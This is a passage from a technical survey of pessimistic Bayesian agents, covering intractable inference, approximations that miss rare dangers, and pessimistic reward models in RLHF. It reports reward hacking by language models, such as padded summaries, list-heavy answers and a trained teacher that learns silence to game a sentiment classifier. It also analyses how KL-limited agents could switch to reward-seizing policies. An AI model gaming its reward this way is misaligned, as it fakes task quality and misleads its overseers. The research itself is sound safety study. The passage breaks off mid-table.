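All these designs need information that an agent with a single pessimistic value doesn't. SafeOpt needs a measurable quantity and a threshold, DOPE and SOOPER need a cost for every step, and the guardrails need data from which to learn what harm is. A cost function that counts only collisions won't stop the robot from hitting a sprinkler valve and flooding the warehouse. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem covers such undescribed events, but it requires the agent to be cautious about almost everything new.

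A description of harm can greatly reduce how much an agent gives up by being cautious. In the forum post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions and neutral about the rest. His agent learns in a world-model supplied by an adversary. The model must explain the data nearly as well as the best model does, but otherwise the adversary chooses it to make the agent's rewards as low as possible. An adversary with enough freedom could claim that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, and the agent would then avoid ferries. If the designer has a dataset of truths and lies, the agent can instead be pessimistic only about whether it is telling a lie, and stay neutral about ferries.

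Suppose five models fit the labelled examples equally well. For a new statement, four of them assign a 2% probability to its being a lie, and the fifth assigns 60%. An agent that is pessimistic about lying uses the 60% rather than the average of 13.6%, and keeps quiet.

Pessimism can protect against some lies that people wouldn't recognize. If the labels are correct, they are equally consistent with a model that detects false statements and a model that predicts what a person would call false. Only the first would flag a lie subtle enough to fool people, but a pessimistic agent acts on the warning if either model flags the statement. This works only if the agent's candidate models include one that detects false statements. Cohen applies the same reasoning to a vault where a thief has faked what the cameras show, and argues that the alarm should sound if any plausible model predicts that the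 diamond is gone.

Cohen adds that too much pessimism would be a graceful failure, since an agent that can't act is useless but not catastrophic. That is true of an agent that declines to answer a question, but less so of a robot that stops in front of a forklift. If an agent is pessimistic about only some questions, choosing those questions is part of designing it to be safe. For example, an agent that is pessimistic only about lying will still drive through a sprinkler valve if it expects more reward on average from doing so, although it will truthfully announce its plan.

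## How hard is exact Bayesian inference, and what do approximations lose?

Most theorems about cautious Bayesian agents assume that the agent knows its exact posterior and can find the best plan for it. Both are too hard for real agents except in small problems. Even with unlimited computing power, an agent would gain some kinds of confidence extremely slowly. Practical algorithms reduce computation mainly by ignoring very improbable hypotheses. This usually makes little difference to an agent that averages over its beliefs, but a pessimistic agent's safety may depend on those hypotheses.

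### Posteriors that no program can finish computing

AIXI's prior comes from Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. To find the prior probability of a sequence of observations, a computer could run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those whose output matches. The total rises toward the right answer. But a program that has printed nothing so far may still print a match later, and no general method can determine whether it will, so nobody can know how far the total still has to rise. The probability of the next observation is a ratio of two such totals, so estimates of it can rise or fall.

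Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, sort these quantities by how closely a computer can approach them.

| Level | What a computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | reach any desired accuracy and know when it has | a plan within ε of the best in a known, computable environment |
| Lower semicomputable | approach the answer from below, without knowing how close it is | Solomonoff's prior probability of a sequence |
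| Limit computable | approach the answer from either side, without knowing how close it is | Solomonoff's probability of the next observation |
| Beyond these | not even that | AIXI with an infinite horizon, as originally defined |

AIXI is in the last row for two reasons. If two actions have exactly the same value, increasingly accurate estimates may keep reversing their ranking, so the choice never settles. The original definition of value also counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations, and a computer cannot verify that. Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any action within ε of the best and the second by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable, which they consider the minimum requirement for an ideal agent because a less computable one would be useless as a guide to practical research. Leike also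 describes a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, so an agent can explore thoroughly and still be limit computable.

Limit computability is still a weak basis for a safety mechanism. The Golden Handcuffs agent calls a mentor when the value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that this condition is undecidable. A program that approximates this check has to act at some point, even though more computing might have reversed its answer.

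Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. The usual reply is that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that computable approximations do not always converge, so a designer who replaces the exact prior with one can no longer count on the data to correct an unlucky choice of machine.

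### Finite problems can be intractable too

Cohen and Hutter avoid incomputability by limiting the time and memory of their world-models. Their appendix gives an algorithm for finding the set of models that holds more than β of the posterior:

1. Go through the models in order of prior probability, and multiply each prior by the probability that the model gave to the history.
2. Keep track of the total prior probability of the models not yet checked. No model can give the history a probability above 1, so this total limits how much the unchecked models could add.
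3. Stop when the best models found so far would make up more than β of the posterior even if the unchecked models added that much.

The algorithm always finishes, but it usually takes a long time. After 1,000 observations as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, even the true model assigns the history a probability of only $2^{-1000}$. The algorithm can stop only when the unchecked models have less prior probability than that. If the prior halves with every extra bit of program length, the algorithm has to check essentially every program shorter than 1,000 bits.

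Inference can also be intractable when the number of possibilities is finite. A belief network is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few others. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) cites Cooper's result that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby's result that even crude approximations can be intractable.

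Suppose a warehouse has 60 switches, each on or off with probability 1/2. A fire starts only if 250 conditions all hold, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 31 is on". This description is short, but the probability of a fire is hard to compute. It is above zero exactly when some setting of the switches meets every condition, and all known methods for deciding whether such a setting exists take exponentially long in the worst case. Estimating the probability to within a factor of two is just as hard, because the estimate must be zero if a fire is impossible and positive otherwise. If only one setting starts a fire, random simulation needs about $10^{18}$ runs to find it.

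These are worst-case results, and *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* stresses that they don't rule out simplifying a particular network. Inference is easy in many real networks. But the example suggests that questions about rare disasters, which a cautious agent most needs to answer, may be among the harder to answer.

### How beliefs multiply in planning

Finding the best policy for a known MDP takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Planning is harder in POMDPs, where the agent cannot see part of the state. Leike and Hutter cite results showing that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected value is PSPACE-complete, and that planning with an infinite horizon is undecidable. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, but the hardest ones probably take exponential time. The PSPACE-completeness result holds even if the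 agent's actions never change the hidden part of the state, so uncertainty about which world-model is true is enough to make planning this hard.

Every possible history leads to its own posterior. If the warehouse robot has four actions and each can produce three observations, the number of histories grows twelvefold with every step, reaching 62 billion after 10 steps and about $4\times10^{21}$ after 20. A computer can examine the histories one branch at a time, which saves memory but not time.

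In a bandit, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the agent only has to distinguish counts of successes and failures for each arm. After 100 rounds, there are about 177,000 possible sets of counts with two arms, which is manageable, but about $5\times10^{21}$ with ten arms.

Cohen and Hutter's planning algorithm uses no such shortcuts. It lists every history up to the point where discounting makes later rewards negligible, which is 459 steps ahead at $\gamma=0.99$ and an accuracy of 0.01. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are $8^{459}$ histories, or about $10^{414}$. The algorithm also takes the minimum over world-models separately at each step, while the agent's definition takes it once for the whole plan. The computed agent is therefore more pessimistic than the defined one, because an imagined adversary can switch models midway, as with the rectangular sets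 of robust planning. The precedent argument still holds, since the adversary can choose the world-model in which a new event ends all reward.

### Confidence about forever

Computing power does not help with the third difficulty. Solomonoff induction learns to predict quickly. If a predictor that knew the true environment would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ plus a number of order $\sqrt E$. But this does not imply that it quickly becomes confident that something will *never* happen.

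A world-model can match the true environment until step $N$ and then give terrible rewards forever. Its program has to contain $N$, but some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as $10^{10^{10}}$. No robot will run that long, so its observations will never make this model less probable relative to the true one. More generally, the largest number that a program of $n$ bits can print grows faster with $n$ than any computable function. However long the agent has run, some later step has a short description, so the agent's confidence that its rewards will stay good forever can grow more slowly than any computable function.

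*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves a similar result about events. As an agent ages, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, much as describing what was new last month takes more words than describing what was new in the second month of your life. But this complexity also grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

Ebtekar and Cohen get around the problem by looking only at the near future. Their limit on false alarms about the very next reward extends to any fixed number of steps ahead. Let $\alpha_{t,t+s}$ be the probability that the agent gives at step $t$ to a negative reward exactly $s$ steps later. If negative rewards never occur, then

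$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\alpha_{t,t+s}\Big]\ \le\ s\,\ln\frac1{w(\mu)} .$$

The proof divides the agent's life into $s$ interleaved series of predictions, so that each prediction in a series is resolved before the next one begins. The next-step bound of $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ then applies to each series.

With $w(\mu)=2^{-100}$, the expected number of times the agent assigns at least 1% probability to a negative reward on the next step is at most about 6,900. For a reward 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 690,000. The bound grows with $s$, the number of steps ahead, so it doesn't cover an infinite horizon, but a discounting agent doesn't need it to. At $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of $L=2^{20}$ that begins 2,000 steps from now and lasts forever lowers today's value by only 0.002.

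### Where exact updating is cheap

Some priors make Bayes' rule easy to apply. For a variable with a few possible outcomes, a Dirichlet prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations, and each real observation adds one to the count for its outcome. Suppose a robot can cross a ramp, slip or stall, and its prior counts each outcome once. After 17 crossings, two slips and no stalls, the counts are 18, 3 and 1, so the robot assigns probability 1/22 to stalling next time. The robot can keep separate counts for every state and action, but then data from one ramp doesn't change its beliefs about another.

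Gaussian processes, the models behind SafeOpt, generalize between similar situations and have exact posteriors. The standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. It is manageable for a thousand points, but a million would take a billion times as long, and storing the table of correlations would take about eight terabytes.

Cheap updating doesn't make planning cheap. The ten-armed bandit has the simplest possible posterior and still has too many future beliefs to list.

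### Planning and inference by sampling

Monte Carlo tree search examines only a sample of the possible futures. BAMCP, which Guez, Silver and Dayan introduced in 2012, applies it to Bayes-adaptive planning:

1. Draw one world-model from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a future in that model. In situations that earlier simulations have already reached, choose the action with the highest average return plus a bonus for having few trials, as in UCB1.
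3. On reaching a new situation, add it to the search tree and finish the simulation with a simple default policy.
4. Update the average returns of the actions taken, and start again with a new draw. When time runs out, take the action with the best average.

The algorithm never updates the posterior inside the tree. A simulation is more likely to reach a history that its model makes likely, so the averages there give more weight to the models that fit that history. ρUCT, which Veness and colleagues published in 2011 as an approximation of AIXI, instead draws each observation from a mixture of models and updates the mixture as the simulation proceeds.

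Both algorithms need to sample from a posterior. Exact inference is infeasible when the world-model is a large neural network, and Lin and colleagues add that earlier tree-search methods failed to scale to high-dimensional tasks. A common substitute for exact inference is an ensemble, in which the designer trains several networks from different random starting points and treats them as draws from the posterior.

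Lin and colleagues bound the error from approximating the full belief with their ensemble. For $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, 1,000 state-action pairs and a 5% failure probability, the bound for 100 equally weighted networks is about 4,600. No two policies can differ by more than 200 in total reward, so a bound this large guarantees nothing. Getting the bound below 200 would take about 52,000 networks. The real error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

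Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, such as a bell curve over the network's weights, and adjusts $q$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. This divergence barely increases when $q$ omits unlikely models. If $q$ matches the posterior except for omitting a group of models with total probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$, or about $p$ when $p$ is small. Omitting a one-in-a-thousand danger therefore gives a divergence of only about 0.001. Merging separate possibilities can also mislead, as Lin and colleagues warn about averages of posteriors with several peaks. For example, if a forklift will turn either left or right, averaging the two predicts that it will go straight ahead.

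### How close do trained predictors come?

A network can also learn to predict as a Bayesian would without representing a posterior. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors trained on sequences drawn from a Bayesian mixture. A predictor's expected training loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the divergence between the mixture's predictions and the predictor's. If this gap stays finite however long the sequence, the predictor's total squared error also stays finite in every environment in the mixture.

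The average weights the gap in each environment by its prior probability $w$, so an average gap of η allows a gap of up to η/$w$ in a single environment. This bound is finite but can be large. For η = 0.01 and $w=5\times10^{-7}$, it is 20,000. The training loss can therefore be nearly perfect even if the approximation is poor in improbable environments.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) measures the gap between language models and exact Bayesian inference on problems where the exact answer is known. It compares the probabilities that models give for the next digit in a series of numbers with those of exact Bayesian linear regression. On the simpler task, the divergence of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.39 bits to 0.13 as its support increased from 25 to 100. On a task with two input variables, it fell from 0.67 to 0.32.

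With more support, the predictions moved closer to the Bayesian ones but remained visibly different. On the simpler task, the absolute differences in probability still added up to 0.29 at the highest level of support. Errors of that size may not matter to an agent that acts on its average prediction, but they would hide the effect of a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million. The experiment also used a familiar kind of problem with a known answer, so it can't show how accurate a model's uncertainty is in situations unlike its training data, where a cautious agent relies on it most.

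### Hypotheses too improbable to sample

Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem protects against a new event only while the worst-case set contains an environment that matches the true one except that the event ends all reward. If the event adds 20 bits to the program and the true model has a posterior probability of 0.5, this alternative has a posterior weight of about $5\times10^{-7}$. Exact inference would include it in the set at a high enough β, but an agent that uses posterior samples would almost certainly never draw it.

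| Weight of the model | Chance that 100 samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 63% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.005% | about 6 million |

Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the number of samples needed. An agent that takes the worst of 100 samples is pessimistic to roughly the 1% level, regardless of the β its designer intended.

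Averaging over samples has the same weakness when the losses are extreme. Suppose the twin has a weight of $5\times10^{-7}$, and the Golden Handcuffs agent uses $L$ = 4 million. The exact average is low enough that the agent calls a mentor. But 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of missing the twin, and the estimated value would then be close to 1.

Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will preserve their results in practice, and they expect any good heuristic for Bayesian reasoning to benefit their agent too. That is plausible for the agent's ability to predict and plan, but less clearly so for its safety. A heuristic normally counts as good if it predicts well, and dropping the twins doesn't make predictions worse until the event happens.

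### Searching for the worst model that fits

Instead of waiting for a bad model to turn up at random, an agent can look for one, as the adversary in *Safety cases for Pessimism* does. The adversary's model has to fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and Cohen lets the measure of fit include a penalty for complexity. In Bayesian terms, one can write a model's loss as

$$\text{loss}(\nu)=-\log_2 w(\nu)-\log_2\nu(h_{<t}),$$

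and let the adversary choose any model whose loss is within $B$ bits of the lowest. This admits every model with a posterior probability of at least $2^{-B}$ times that of the most probable one.

The twin fits the past exactly as well as the true environment, so its only disadvantage is its 20 extra bits. If the true environment has the lowest loss, the twin becomes eligible when $B$ reaches 20. For an event that adds 200 bits, $B$ must reach 200, whereas sampling would need more than $10^{60}$ draws. The agent then trains inside the adversary's world-model, where it can try a novel action and experience the punishment without doing any damage. Cohen argues that the agent therefore first encounters novel actions in training rather than in the real world.

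RAMBO, an offline algorithm that Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, already used a search of this kind. It alternates between improving a policy in a learned world-model and changing the model so that the policy does worse, while keeping the model accurate on the recorded data.

It is less clear whether such a search would find the twins, and the first obstacle is precision. With a million observations, 20 bits amount to 0.00002 bits per observation, a difference that could easily be lost in training noise. A limit of 0.001 bits per observation would be more workable, but it would give the adversary 1,000 bits in total, enough to construct far more elaborate dangers than the designer intended. The agent might then have no permitted actions.

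The second obstacle is that a neural network has no simple equivalent of program length. An event with a short description may require large changes to the network, and the usual penalties on its weights don't measure the 20 bits in the theorem. The network may also be unable to lower its predictions for one event without lowering them for similar, harmless events that appear in the data.

A third obstacle is the search itself. Training by gradient descent changes the model in small steps, each of which has to lower the predicted reward. This can work well if the agent's current plan leads directly to a suspicious action, because the adversary benefits immediately from punishing it. But it works badly for the warehouse fire that starts only when 250 conditions hold, because meeting some of them does not lower the predicted reward. If the search finds a plausible model with a disaster, the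 agent has a definite reason to be cautious. The precedent theorem requires the twin to be in the set, and an unsuccessful search does not show that the set contains no such model.

The adversary removes much of the problem of rarity, but the method then relies on an optimizer working well instead of on a proof. Cohen's post gives an argument for the method but no experiments. One could test it directly by planting a known low-weight danger in a small problem where exact inference is possible and checking how often the adversary finds it.

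### When no model is true

All these methods approximate a posterior over some class of models. If the true environment isn't in the class, even the exact posterior can become confidently wrong. For example, the robot considers a ramp either dry, with a 10% chance of slipping, or icy, with a 50% chance, and starts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the real chance is 25% and the robot slips on 25 of 100 crossings, it becomes 99.5% sure that the ramp is dry. If the real chance is 30% and it slips 30 times, it becomes 99.7% sure that the ramp is icy. With enough data, the posterior settles on whichever model in the class predicts best on average, so the robot's growing certainty doesn't show that the model is accurate.

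Pessimism over the posterior doesn't prevent this. At β = 0.99, the worst-case set after those 25 slips contains only the dry model, so the pessimistic robot also plans for a 10% chance of slipping. Raising β to 0.999 returns the icy model to the set, but it drops out again after another 100 crossings with the same share of slips, and the same eventually happens at any fixed β below 1.

A limit on the loss per observation works better here. With 25% slips, the icy model's predictions are worse than the dry model's by only 0.06 bits per crossing, so an adversary with a limit of 0.1 bits could use the icy model forever. If the ramp really were dry, the difference would be 0.53 bits, and the adversary would soon have to give up the icy model. With such a limit, though, the robot can never settle questions on which the models differ only slightly. Models that leave some probabilities open, as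 in infra-Bayesianism, also avoid the problem, since "a slip has a chance of between 10% and 50%" is true in both cases.

Lin and colleagues include the possibility of a missing truth in their bound on how far the pessimistic estimate can exceed a policy's real value. If the true dynamics have probability δ of being absent from the ensemble, and the nearest model's predictions are then off by a total variation of up to $d$, the bound grows by

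$$\frac{2\,\delta\,\gamma^2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,d ,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$ and δ and $d$ both equal to 1%, this is 196, almost the whole range of possible returns. Small errors matter this much because they can accumulate over a long horizon.

Cohen and Hutter's safety bound applies only if the model class contains a true model. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee against new events doesn't need a true model, but it requires the exact universal prior, including the improbable programs that every practical approximation leaves out. A designer who restricts the class to make it computable therefore loses that guarantee too.

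## Does pessimism help when language models are trained on learned rewards?

The robot in the earlier examples was uncertain about the world, but it could observe its own reward. A language model that writes summaries has no such reward, because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary. Developers usually learn one from people's judgements instead, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$ for prompt $x$ is

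$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}},$$

so an answer that scores one point more should win 73% of the time.

Developers then optimize the language model's answers for a high score. The simpler method, called best-of-N, is to sample N answers and return the one with the highest score. The other is to train the language model itself by reinforcement learning. The reward model is fairly accurate on answers like the ones people compared, but searching for high scores also turns up answers that the reward model overrates, which is the optimizer's curse again. Eventually the answers get worse even as the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

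The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the base model, which is the language model before this training. If the base model does something once in a hundred times, a policy that always does it has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

A pessimistic designer can train several reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and combine their scores cautiously. The two most common rules are the worst case and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

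$$r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{penalized}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(r_i-\bar r)^2 .$$

Suppose five reward models give one answer 2.2, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −1.5, and all give another answer 1.0. The first answer has the higher average, 1.28 to 1.0. Its worst score is −1.5, and its penalized score with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.31, so both cautious rules choose the second answer.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in a simulation. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

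In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when labels were flipped. Plain averaging also helped, but led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later got similar gold scores with less compute by using one network with three outputs.

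These gains are real within the simulation, because the small models had to learn the gold model's preferences. The simulation doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to people's preferences.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons similar to their training data. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

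Eisenstein and colleagues had to put the reward models' scores on a common scale before combining them. Human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model's scores can be shifted by any constant. The lowest of five scores could then be lowest only because its model has the lowest constant. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

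In one test with the largest of these reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model had a win rate of 85.3% against the language model's ordinary summaries. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five models pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may share the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, as a second judge. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles help, but they also showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first judge's had.

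Most of the benefit came from having several different reward models rather than from pessimism. Averaging their scores usually worked as well as anything else, and taking the lowest score generally worked worse.

Five specific hacks persisted under every method of combining the ensemble's scores. When trained to be helpful, the assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all members of the ensemble gave the hacked outputs high scores.

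Suppose five reward models all overrate long summaries by 2 points and also have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the five scores is on average 0.58 below their mean, so an ensemble that uses the lowest score still overrates long summaries by 1.42 points on average. A penalty for disagreement does no better, because an error shared by all five models creates no disagreement. Models in an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in the data, but far from the data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

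### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Instead of hoping that one member of an ensemble will object, one can search for a reward model that does. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune an ordinary reward model by solving

$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,L(r).$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that $r$ gives to the answers of policy $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ imitates the answers in the dataset, and $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons. The search is similar to the adversarial world-model in *Safety cases for Pessimism*, but here the adversary controls the reward.

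In principle, this requires training a new policy after every change to $r$. Xu and colleagues avoid that by restricting $\pi$ to best-of-N policies, since the best such policy for a given reward model picks the sampled answer with the highest score under that model. Their algorithm, PET, samples 64 answers to each prompt, finds the one that the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that answer's score relative to a reference answer as far as the human comparisons allow.

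They prove that, if the true reward is among the candidate reward models, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any best-of-N policy that the data cover. Offline guarantees usually take this form, and the constants are large. With scores that can range from −5 to 5, a coverage coefficient of 1 and a logarithmic term of only 10, the bound guarantees nothing for fewer than about 75 million comparisons.

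The experiments used a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. A separate model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged how often its summaries were better than human ones. With best-of-64, PET raised this win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The table shows the results when reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N.

| Reward model | With KL penalty: win rate | Divergence (nats) | Without: win rate | Divergence (nats) |
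|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while optimizing the pessimistic one didn't. But the pessimistic model reached 40.8% without the penalty, hardly better than the ordinary model's 40.2% with it, so pessimism mostly replaced the penalty rather than improving the result. Using both was worse than using either one, which suggests that combining them accounted for the same uncertainty twice.

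The gain was clearer on a second task, which was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that measured success had also labelled the training pairs, so it was the true reward. PET with reinforcement learning scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the next-best method.

Other papers derive the pessimism differently. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each score with a probability distribution over scores and derives a single pessimistic reward from it. For a bell-shaped distribution, one standard worst-case reward is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the rule Coste and colleagues used. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the worst case over an ensemble without training a separate reward model. Each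 member's implied rewards are calculated from how much training changed the probabilities of different answers.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Pessimism can also be used when the language model and the reward model are both fixed. Suppose nearly all of a model's answers have a score of 0.5, but one in 10,000 is worthless and the reward model gives it a 1. The reward model is still almost perfect on average. Best-of-N, which returns the answer with the highest reward out of N, picks the worthless answer whenever it appears. That happens 1% of the time with 100 answers and 56% of the time with 8,192.

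Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and let $C$ measure how well the base model covers the policy used for comparison. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss of best-of-N is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. More samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them, but also that an overrated one is. With the best choice of N, the guaranteed loss is of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. The lowest loss any method can guarantee is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are 0.046 and 0.01.

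Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower figure. It returns answer $y$ with a probability close to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and the algorithm chooses $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The designer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value means more caution. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, the worthless answer becomes only 11 times as probable as before. Its probability is then 0.11%, however many samples the algorithm draws. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the designer usually doesn't know.

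Huang and colleagues measured correctness rather than reward-model scores. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
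| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because the table uses the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic method but a fixed N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts a small advantage when answers are simply right or wrong, and they expect a larger one for tasks such as judging whole proofs.

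*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-N but ranks the answers by a lower confidence bound on the score. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average reward may not mean much in practice and use the win rate instead. By that standard, earlier alternatives to best-of-N are provably suboptimal, and a simple variant of best-of-N removes reward hacking while keeping the best possible rate. Block is an author of both analyses, so the disagreement is about what to measure, not about the mathematics.

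### What a divergence penalty lets through

The KL penalty is also a kind of caution, since it keeps the policy near behavior for which there are data. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under the penalty has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. The exponential can outweigh a small prior. With $\beta=0.05$, the probability of the worthless answer in the previous example rises from 0.01% to 69%. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces it to 1.5%, so the result depends heavily on a setting that is hard to choose in advance.

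In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell raise a deeper problem with the penalty. It limits divergence from the base model, which only predicts the behavior of human demonstrators the designer trusts. Because of its uncertainty, the base model might give a 1% chance to an action the demonstrators would never take. A policy that always takes that action has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrators.

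A Bayesian base model has to leave such possibilities open, above all in new situations. The theorem shows that an agent can exploit this:

1. The base model averages over all programs that might describe the demonstrators, and shorter programs get more weight.
2. Take any of these programs and a simple event $E$ that hasn't happened yet. A slightly longer program behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Let $\Delta$ be the number of extra bits it needs, mainly to describe $E$, the reward and a search for such a policy.
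3. As with the twins in Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem, no earlier data can count against the longer program. When $E$ happens, a share of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the base model's belief therefore predicts reward-seeking.
4. An agent that switches to this policy after $E$ pays at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, for the rest of its life.

With $\Delta=100$, the total is 69 nats. Even a limit of 0.001 nats per action allows 1,000 nats over a million actions. More demonstrations help very little, because the new events still available to the agent are almost as simple as before. Here the longer program makes a new event an opportunity for the agent, whereas the twins in the precedent theorem made a pessimistic agent avoid new events.

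The result matters if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous, for example because they seize control of the reward. It also concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because the constrained agent would then increase the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even if the base model perfectly copied the demonstrators. KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions that the base model gives zero probability.

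### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They had Mixtral, an open model from 2023, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained only the teacher's side. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

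The trained teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first silences used much of the budget, but once they had set a pattern, the base model also predicted silence, so further silences used almost none of it. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

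GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations without knowing the reward.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
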